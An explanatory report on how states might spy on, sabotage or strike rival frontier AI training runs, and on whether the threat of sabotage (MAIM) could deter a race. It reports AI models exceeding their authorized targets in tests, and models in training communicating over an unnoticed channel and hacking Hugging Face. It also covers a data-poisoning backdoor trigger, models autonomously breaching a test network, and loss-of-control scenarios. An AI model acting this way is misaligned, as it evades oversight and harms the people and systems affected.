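# International coordination and interference with frontier AI training runs

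## What a frontier training run is and why rival states worry about it

International coordination on frontier AI training means agreements between governments to limit or supervise the computations that produce frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Each such computation, called a training run, turns data into a model and runs continuously for weeks or months. Frontier runs need very large computing sites, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Governments could therefore agree to restrict what happens inside these sites, but a hostile government could find them and disrupt the work. Interference means any deliberate act by a state to slow, damage or stop another state's AI training, from hidden tampering to armed attack.

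### What happens in a training run

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. At the start they are random, so the model produces gibberish. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds in text split into small pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm works out how much each parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts all the parameters slightly. The run repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

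AI chips do the arithmetic, carrying out enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Tens of thousands of them work together on one model, each handling part of the data or part of the model. They must keep exchanging results, so a single faulty chip can hold up the rest. Developers have mostly put the chips for a run in one data center, or a few close together, with very fast links between them.

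Such a site draws as much electricity as a city. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, calculates the demand by multiplying the power of each chip by the number of chips, then by 1.82 for the surrounding servers and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. For 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 700 watts each, this gives about 138 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use on average.

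Hardware at this scale fails often, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can restart. After a crash, the developer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Anyone who copies a checkpoint file has the partly trained model.

Pretraining produces a model that can continue text plausibly but is still some way from being able to finish a job. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming assignments, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm shifts the parameters toward whatever scored well. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (efforts to make a model behave as people intend). Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which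 separate copies of the model can do with little communication between them. This stage is therefore easier to spread over several sites than pretraining.

Developers also use a good deal of computing before the main run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies test many training recipes in smaller experiments before they commit to a long and costly pretraining run. A developer keeps what it learns from those experiments even if the main run fails.

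### How much computation a run takes

Specialists measure the size of a run in compute, the number of single arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. When the hardware is known, the estimate is a multiplication:

compute = chips × speed × share of time in use × duration

Speed here means the peak number of operations a chip can perform each second. The share in use is the fraction of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. They run below their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts the share at 30 to 50 percent for large runs.

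A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of an H100), performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second when running at 40 percent of capacity. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. The same run would take 193 days at 30 percent of capacity and 116 days at 50 percent.

That worked figure is an illustration, and no longer the top of the range. It matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. The largest estimate now belongs to GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures. On the same 100,000 chips that run would last nine months. In practice developers use more chips:

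| Site | Size in H100-equivalents | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100,000 | 145 | 272 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 179 | 336 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | 10 | 18 |

The site sizes come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*. The durations are calculated from the formula at 40 percent use, assuming that a whole site works on one run. Colossus 2 doesn't operate that way, because SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns the site's chips and shares them with Anthropic and others.

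A second way to estimate training compute doesn't require knowing the hardware. For standard language models, compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate the correction. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about 83 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

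Companies rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders have to make rough estimates. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate when the technical details are good, a factor of 10 when they are weaker, and a factor of 31 when the estimate is mostly guesswork. Even if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is accurate to within a factor of 3, its training run could have used anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure, so a larger run than Astra's may well exist.

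Growth in the largest training runs is also hard to measure. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, record training compute should have risen more than sixfold between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, but estimates show that it not quite doubled. Missing data may explain some of the gap, and so may the shift toward experiments and more efficient methods that Transformer reports. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has still doubled every seven months since August 2024.

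For now, size makes these projects visible. Epoch AI, a nonprofit without a government's intelligence services, estimates the capacity of the Chinese site at Horinger from satellite images, its cooling equipment, company disclosures and knowledge of the chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that rivals can probably see a good deal while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Visibility could fall if developers spread training across more clusters, which Epoch AI says they can already do when they want more compute than one cluster provides.

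### Who trains frontier models, and where

The seven largest training runs for which estimates exist all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic, another American frontier developer, is missing from that list, probably because nobody has a good figure for its runs. Epoch AI counts these five companies as the best-resourced frontier developers and estimates that together they used somewhat less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the remaining compute, which belonged to or served other users, could be repurposed. This matters to anyone who hopes to limit training by monitoring only five companies.

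China is the only other country with developers near the frontier, but it has far less computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of China's Horinger site at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in the United States, but a newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers that share to between 5 and 6 percent. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only some months. The exact lag depends on the tests used, and it is weak evidence of who could afford the next, much larger run.

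China's shortage of AI chips will not end soon. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, lacks the fast memory these chips need, and from about 2028 the lower performance of each chip will limit Huawei more than the memory shortage does. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Smugglers also bring finished chips into China, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so their models are also available outside China.

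It is less clear than American debate tends to assume that the Chinese government is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually seen as the goal of the race. AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not as central there as in Silicon Valley, and acknowledges that it may never be.

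### Two fears about a rival's run

A government might worry that a rival's project will succeed. It might also worry that the project will go wrong. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, set these two fears side by side and argue that either one gives a state reason to threaten sabotage. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.)

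One fear is that a rival's training run will succeed in producing superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The US government uses "Super Intelligence" much more broadly, as its name for all AI.) Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up every branch of military research at once, and they distinguish two levels of advantage that could result. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear forces would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would neutralize those forces as well. Nuclear powers feel safe largely because some of their weapons, hidden in submarines or on mobile launchers, would survive a first strike. AI that located all of these weapons, or made a near-perfect missile defense possible, would end that safety, and the other states'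 survival would then depend on what the winner chose to do.

CNAS disputes that building AGI would automatically make a state powerful. The state would still have to apply AGI at a cost competitive with other methods, and some attempts would fail. Its disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues arises partly because CNAS writes about machines that match people, while they write about machines far beyond human ability. The rest of the disagreement is about speed. If turning a capable model into usable military power takes years, a rival has time to catch up, copy the model or build defenses, but if it takes months, the rival may conclude that it has to act before the training run ends. Nobody has yet observed a state turn AGI into military power, so both sides argue from analogy. Governments will have to decide under the same uncertainty, and CNAS itself advises Washington to run an exercise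 on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

The other fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Developers train a model by rewarding behavior rather than writing down its aims, and whatever produces that behavior is spread across a vast number of parameters that nobody can fully interpret. A model may therefore do well in training and still pursue something its developers did not intend. They can correct this in a weak system, but a superintelligent one might prevent them from doing so.

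Barnett and Scher regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. CNAS lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China, alongside economic growth, influence over information, new weapons and domestic political upheaval. Direct evidence exists only for milder failures. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Models therefore do overreach in this way, and better training can stop them from doing so in a given test. Experts disagree about how far these findings carry over to systems much more capable than their testers.

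A government that fears only a rival's success has reason to slow the rival and speed up its own program, while one that fears loss of control has reason to slow everyone, itself included, because that danger does not depend on who trained the system. Most governments that take the subject seriously will have both fears to some degree, and rushing to stay ahead of a rival leaves less time for the safety work that would make loss of control less likely.

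### Deterrence and arms control

Deterrence is one of two long-standing ways for states to live with a rival's dangerous technology short of war. It means discouraging an act by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. In the simplest version, a government holds back when p × C is greater than G, where G is the gain it expects, C is the harm threatened in return, and p is its own estimate of the chance that the threat will be carried out. Even a terrible threat therefore deters little if nobody believes it. Deterrence can work by threatening punishment, as when nuclear powers promise to retaliate, or by denial, which means making the attempt likely to fail. The threat must also come with a believable promise that restraint brings safety, since a state that expects an attack either way gains nothing by holding back.

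The best-known case is Mutual Assured Destruction, in which each nuclear power could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues believe a similar standoff is forming around AI, in which states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than retaliate with nuclear weapons. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit weapons or the means of making them. The parties don't have to trust or like each other. Each accepts the limit because the others do too, and because it prefers the limit to an unrestrained race. But each would do better still if it cheated while the others complied, so an agreement depends on each side being able to detect cheating early enough to respond.

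The two approaches can support each other. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defenses against missiles so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. Each checked the other's compliance largely with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

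No comparable treaty covers AI training, although the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks. Barnett and Scher compare a world where threats of sabotage hold AI development back with one where governments have built the shared means to halt it. They rate the danger of war as high in the first and low in the second, but concede that the shared means would be difficult to build. These ratings are their own judgments, and they favor a halt. Testing the judgments requires working out what rival states could do to each other's training runs, whether they would do it, and what an agreement would have to contain before a government could safely rely on it instead of threatening sabotage.

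## How a state could disrupt a rival's training run and how much delay it would gain

No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run. Estimates of what such an attack would achieve have to rely on other evidence, such as how often training runs break down on their own, how sabotage affected Iran's nuclear program, and how Iranian drone strikes in 2026 affected Amazon's data centers.

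Getting into a rival's systems is only part of what makes interference feasible. Sabotage doesn't make a rival forget how to train a model, so what the attacker mainly gains is time:

delay = lost work + diagnosis + repair

The total delay is the training time lost since the last sound checkpoint, plus the time engineers need to find out what went wrong and get the run going again. A government would compare this delay with the lead it hopes to close or protect. With China only months behind the United States, a six-week delay would matter to both countries, but hardly any government would risk exposure for a delay of two days.

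### From spying to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's options as a ladder, on which each rung is more visible and more dangerous than the one below.

The lowest rung is espionage. Intelligence agencies find out where a rival trains its models, when a run will start and who works on it. This causes no delay, but the higher rungs depend on it because an attacker has to know which of a company's many sites holds the run it wants to disrupt. Successful spying goes unnoticed, but if it fails, the victim may catch an insider or match the intruders' tools to a known hacking group. States spy on each other constantly and almost never go to war over it, so the usual consequence is an arrest, an expulsion or the loss of a good source. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that one undiscovered flaw in common phone or chat software would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

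The next option is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a run so that it produces a disappointing model or so that chips fail more often than they should. The attacker wants engineers to blame bad luck, and they may well do so, since even an untouched run is hard to predict. The attack is hard to trace because the victim first has to realize that it happened. But the attacker has little control over what follows. It can't easily tell whether the sabotage worked or when the victim will discover it, and a victim that does discover it may suspect sabotage behind every ordinary failure for years.

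An overt cyberattack shuts down a data center's cooling or power, or deletes code. The victim notices within minutes. Governments often name a culprit for a large hack after weeks or months of investigation, but they seldom publish conclusive proof, and the accused state usually denies it. The attacker risks a similar attack in return. It also risks hurting people who have nothing to do with AI, because a power plant that supplies a data center may also supply a city. The attacker probably gets only one good attempt, since the victim will look for the way in and close it.

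A kinetic attack uses physical force, such as a missile strike on a data center. Such a strike is public, and radar and satellites can usually trace a missile to its launch point. Drones launched from nearby, or a sabotage team with explosives, are easier to deny. People on the site may die, and if the site is on a nuclear power's soil, the attack could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that above-ground data centers cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, but they think such strikes are probably unnecessary because cheaper methods would be enough.

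The most extreme options are wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centers at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Nobody would need to trace these actions, because the attacker would want the victim to know who was responsible. They could lead to general war, in which a delay to one training run would be a minor part of the damage on either side.

The ladder ranks attacks by danger, not by how long they delay a training run. Shutting off a data center's power is more dangerous than hidden tampering and may delay the run far less.

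### How long the delay would last

Large training runs already recover from frequent interruptions. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of them. The run still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training because software automatically restarted most jobs from a checkpoint. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

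At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about 47 times a day. Developers of such runs have to automate recovery just to finish, and that also protects them against the crudest sabotage. If the 145-day run on 100,000 chips in the earlier illustration lost 10 percent of its time to faults, an attacker who secretly doubled the number of faults would make it lose roughly another 10 percent. The run would then take 163 days, a delay of 18 days, and the extra faults would show up in any log of failures.

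Other attacks on the same 145-day run would have very different results. The illustrative figures below assume hourly checkpoints with off-site copies, two days to repair a sudden breakdown, ten days to diagnose hidden damage, and six months to replace destroyed chips.

| What happens | Lost work | Diagnosis and repair | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden halt, noticed at once | under 1 hour | 2 days | about 2 days |
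| Hidden damage, found after 30 days | 30 days | 10 days | 40 days |
| All chips destroyed, run moves to an equal site | under 1 hour | 7 days | about 7 days |
| All chips destroyed, no other site | under 1 hour | 180 days | about 180 days |

Hidden damage causes twenty times as much delay as a sudden halt, even though it breaks nothing that engineers need to replace. The delay could also be longer than the table shows, because the 40-day estimate holds only if the engineers can tell when the tampering began and still have a clean checkpoint from before it. If an attack starts on day 60 and they discover it on day 90 but can't date it, they may have to start again from the beginning and lose 90 days of work instead of 30.

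However, tampering can destroy at most all the work done in a run. Repeating this run from scratch would take about 10 days on all of Colossus 2, compared with 179 at China's Horinger site. Hidden sabotage is therefore a greater threat to the side with fewer chips, at least for runs of equal size. The American advantage shrinks if developers use their extra chips to make runs bigger rather than faster, as they generally have.

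Damage that carries over from one run to the next could cause a longer delay. If sabotage of the small experiments before a run made a good training recipe look bad, a developer might abandon it and lose months without knowing why. This may be the longest delay covert sabotage could produce, but nobody has measured it, and an attacker would have no reliable way to cause it.

The delay from physical destruction depends mostly on how much computing power the victim has left. If a strike halfway through the 145-day run destroyed half the chips, the rest could finish the remaining work in 145 days instead of 73. A company with a second site of the same size could lose only the week it takes to move the run there. American developers are better placed to absorb a strike than Chinese ones. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026), a brief for the America First Policy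 Institute, an advocacy group, cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. China's shortage of advanced chips would also slow replacement, though its government might make up some of the difference by ordering other users to hand over their chips.

### Stuxnet and the ByteDance intern

The best-documented act of covert sabotage against a strategic technology is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially admitted responsibility. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of Natanz's roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

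How long this delayed Iran is still disputed. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years, though other experts doubted it. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found the evidence for a serious setback inconclusive and noted that Iran's enrichment capacity grew over the same period. The two sides disagree about how fast Iran would have progressed without the worm, which nobody can observe, and Iran's centrifuges were already unreliable. Losing one machine in nine can't by itself explain a two-year delay, so the higher estimate is plausible only if confusion and caution also slowed Iran considerably. Sanger reported some evidence that they did, describing how Iranian engineers shut down whole groups of 164 machines when a few failed, while they searched for the cause.

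An attacker should not expect to know how much it has slowed a secret training run, given that the dispute is this wide even for a plant that international inspectors visited regularly. Stuxnet also took years to prepare, and its target was industrial equipment that changed little in that time. AI developers constantly rewrite their training software, so a tool built for one version may fail on the next. But unlike sabotage of centrifuges, sabotage of training can cause hidden errors to build up in the model itself, so the victim loses past work as well as future output.

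The closest known case in AI involved a single insider rather than a state. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. It said the intern had tampered with a research team's code in June and July. Media outlets reported that thousands of chips were affected and that losses exceeded $10 million. ByteDance called the reports exaggerated, said its commercial models were unaffected, and sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. If the accusation is true, a junior employee with ordinary access disrupted training at a large AI company for weeks. However, this was a research project, and there is no public estimate of how long the interference delayed the team.

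### Data centers in the Iran war

On March 1, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf were down for more than a day, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

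Iran meant to hit Amazon's data centers. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the American military. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, also judges it highly likely that Iran targeted the Emirati sites deliberately. It notes that the drones were well able to hit something as large as a data center, so Iran did not need hypersonic missiles.

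The outage lasted far longer than the first reports suggested. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and firefighting added water damage. In April further disruption took the whole Bahrain region offline. AWS announced in September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones (separate groups of data centers) (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised only a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. The six months assumed in the table may thus be too short for a site in a war zone, where a company also has little reason to rebuild during the fighting.

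Most customers had used backups or other workarounds to move elsewhere before AWS gave up on recovering their data. A developer could move a training run in the same way if it kept checkpoints at another site and had enough chips there. Having enough chips is the harder condition, because a frontier run needs a second large cluster of scarce AI chips, while a bank's payment system needs a modest number of ordinary servers.

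No frontier training run has been reported at any of the sites Iran hit. But on April 3 the Revolutionary Guard published satellite images of Stargate, a $30 billion OpenAI campus in Abu Dhabi, and threatened to strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. Small Wars Journal adds that Iran's target list had by then grown to 29 technology facilities in four countries. According to TechSpot (2026), the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus could hold roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, the same number as in the illustrative run above. A government has therefore already threatened to strike a site big enough for frontier training. Because the campus is in the Emirates, Iran could have hit American computing power without attacking American soil. But Iran was already at war, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a state at peace would do the same.

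### What AI adds to hacking

Until recently, breaking into a well-defended network took a skilled team. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has now seen AI do it alone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that, like an AI developer, does sensitive commercial research. AISI staff had planted a weak spot in earlier test networks for the models to find, but they planted none in this one, so the models had to discover their own way in.

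GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attempts took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its test networks before.

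The conditions favored the attacker in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public version. The network had automated defenses but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But the models had no login details or internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

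Missing safeguards matter less when the attacker is a government, which might get an unrestricted model from a developer at home or steal one abroad. The lack of human defenders matters more, and how much depends on the type of attack. Spying on a run or halting it suddenly requires getting in and doing one thing, and the test is fairly direct evidence that AI can now handle much of that work. Secretly damaging a run for 30 days also requires staying unnoticed while engineers watch the same machines, which AISI did not test.

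Low cost may change state hacking more than greater skill would, because major powers already employ expert hackers but have too few to attack every target. At $168 per success, a government could try to break into many networks at once, including those of an AI company's smaller suppliers and contractors.

Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. In September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at a record pace, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected attacks to grow because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. By late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Those attacks used only known weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools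 gave typical attackers no new capability. So far AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, although the models that solved Zero Energy can do more than that.

### How well AI companies protect themselves

There is good evidence that AI companies have failed to keep their secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI has said that a Chinese hacking group has tried since at least 2024 to trick its employees into opening malicious messages. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, judged that nobody could yet protect a model's weights from a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

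Other evidence is closer to gossip. Mahmood repeats a joke among employees of one American company that theirs must be the leading Chinese AI lab, because China is probably spying on everything they do. He also cites insiders who believe that foreign states regularly steal frontier models, and a former researcher who complained that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks. These people know the companies well, but some of their remarks date from 2024, and their belief that thefts happen is weaker evidence than a documented theft. Mahmood is also arguing for a tougher American policy toward China, and his title overstates his evidence. He accuses China of a campaign of sabotage, but he documents no sabotage of a training run and describes it only as something China may do in future.

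His strongest technical evidence concerns poisoned training data. In one experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to give a 13-billion-parameter model a hidden trigger. Such a trigger changes the model's behavior in situations the attacker chooses but can leave its general ability intact, so it threatens the model's safety more than the developer's schedule.

Nearly all of this is about theft. Someone who can copy a model's weights may not be able to change them, and tampering with a live run for weeks leaves more chances of discovery than copying a file once. But developers can overlook a problem in training for a long time. The blogger thezvi recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models in training at OpenAI had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI found out only after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity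 test. This wasn't sabotage, and a communication channel is a different problem from a damaged model. Still, since it went unnoticed for months at one of the best-funded developers, 30 days is a plausible guess for how long damage might stay hidden.

Publicly known facts suggest that a capable state could very probably spy on a frontier developer and could probably halt a training run for a few days. Any country with accurate drones or missiles could destroy a data center. It is much less certain whether a state could secretly ruin weeks of training. The lack of known cases doesn't settle the question, because a successful attack would look like a training run that had produced a disappointing model.

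## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter a race

A government that can damage a rival's training run may be unable to deter the rival from starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the threat of sabotage would be enough, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### The case for MAIM

A rival close to superintelligence would threaten other states whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect those states to act before finding out which. Promises of good behavior would not calm them either. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful intent. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.)

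Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Developers already use AI to assist human researchers. In a recursion, thousands of copies of a model would design their successors much faster than humans could, and a lead of a few months could become too large for any rival to close. Because people would supervise little of this work, they could also lose control of the result. Hendrycks and Khoja think even the allies of a state that started a recursion would have reason for alarm.

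Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that such a project is easier to attack than to protect. A developer could build its data center inside a mountain, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and competitors who built above ground would pull ahead.

For these reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default. It would begin without any agreement once each government recognized that the others could wreck its project and had good reason to. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend MAIM, and the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they conflate the prediction with the recommendation. Governments might do well to build the standoff even if it would not arise by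 itself, and if it did arise, it might be more dangerous than the race it replaced.

### Stopping a project or punishing an attack

The name MAIM echoes MAD, the usual abbreviation for Mutual Assured Destruction, but the two threats work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| Response | Destroy the attacker afterwards | Disable the project beforehand |
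| Warning | An unmistakable launch | Months or years of ambiguous signs |
| What the responder needs | Weapons that survive the attack | A way to reach the rival's project |
| Loss to the other side | Its cities | Time, money and equipment |

A nuclear power can wait to act until a rival launches, but under MAIM a government has to act while its rival's work still looks like ordinary business, based on a forecast of where that work will lead.

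Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including a clear trigger, a known attacker and a response that almost certainly succeeds. They argue that MAIM has none of them in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They argue that a government that fears a project only has to disable it, and that sabotage can do that even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They describe the nuclear parallel as a teaching device and consider the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program a closer match.

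Sabotage can stop a project anonymously, but the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program is not an encouraging model. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States do, and years of sabotage did not prevent a war. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, raises a more serious problem in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. In a March 2025 commentary, Mazarr and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

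Hendrycks and Khoja claim less for MAIM than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests. They want it to deter the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can replace it with verifiable limits.

### Making the standoff safer

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the powers spell out the ladder of possible responses, from espionage to missile strikes, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on one data center for the start of a general war. They also propose building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

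Another proposal is an understanding not to fortify data centers, modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits on missile defenses.

The other measures are meant to replace guesswork and attacks. Inspections would help a government tell whether a site is pursuing superintelligence or running a consumer chatbot. AI systems might eventually read code on site and report only whether it complies, which would reveal fewer secrets than a human inspector might. With jointly held off-switches, the powers could halt a dangerous project without attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM need verification and enforcement. Those forms are close to arms control, with sabotage as the penalty for cheating.

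Until such measures exist, deterrence depends on the threat of sabotage alone. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's David Abecassis draws up a checklist from general deterrence theory. In practice, each power must be able to see its rival's progress, agree with the rival on what triggers a response, act in time, delay the rival enough to matter, and make its threat credible.

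### Seeing the rival's progress

Governments can count data centers by satellite, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and buildings are only part of what drives AI progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, and they aren't visible from outside. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built for much less than American frontier models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them. DeepSeek released that model openly, so one kept secret could be even harder to detect.

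Better algorithms also reduce the size of the site needed for a training run. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a site for a run that small would be easy to hide.

Thousands of AI systems doing research inside a company would leave traces in its use of chips and electricity, but from outside, their data center would look much like one that answers customers' questions. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, doubts that external signals alone will reveal whether computing power serves an authorized purpose. Satellite images can therefore help a government estimate how many of these systems a rival could run, but can't show whether it is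 running any. Other clues are just as ambiguous. A company might ration access to its products because it had moved chips to internal research, or because demand had risen.

The best evidence of a rival's progress is in its internal messages, research code and models, so each side would depend on spies and hackers. American companies guard this material poorly. Arnold thinks Chinese developers are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on watching its own citizens. Many of them publish their models, but a published model reveals little about the next one. China may therefore have a clearer view of American progress than the United States has of China's.

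Spying for MAIM is also hard to distinguish from spying to win the race. An agency that copies a rival's model to judge how dangerous it is also acquires the model. The theft would alarm the victim, but it would also narrow the lead that made the project threatening.

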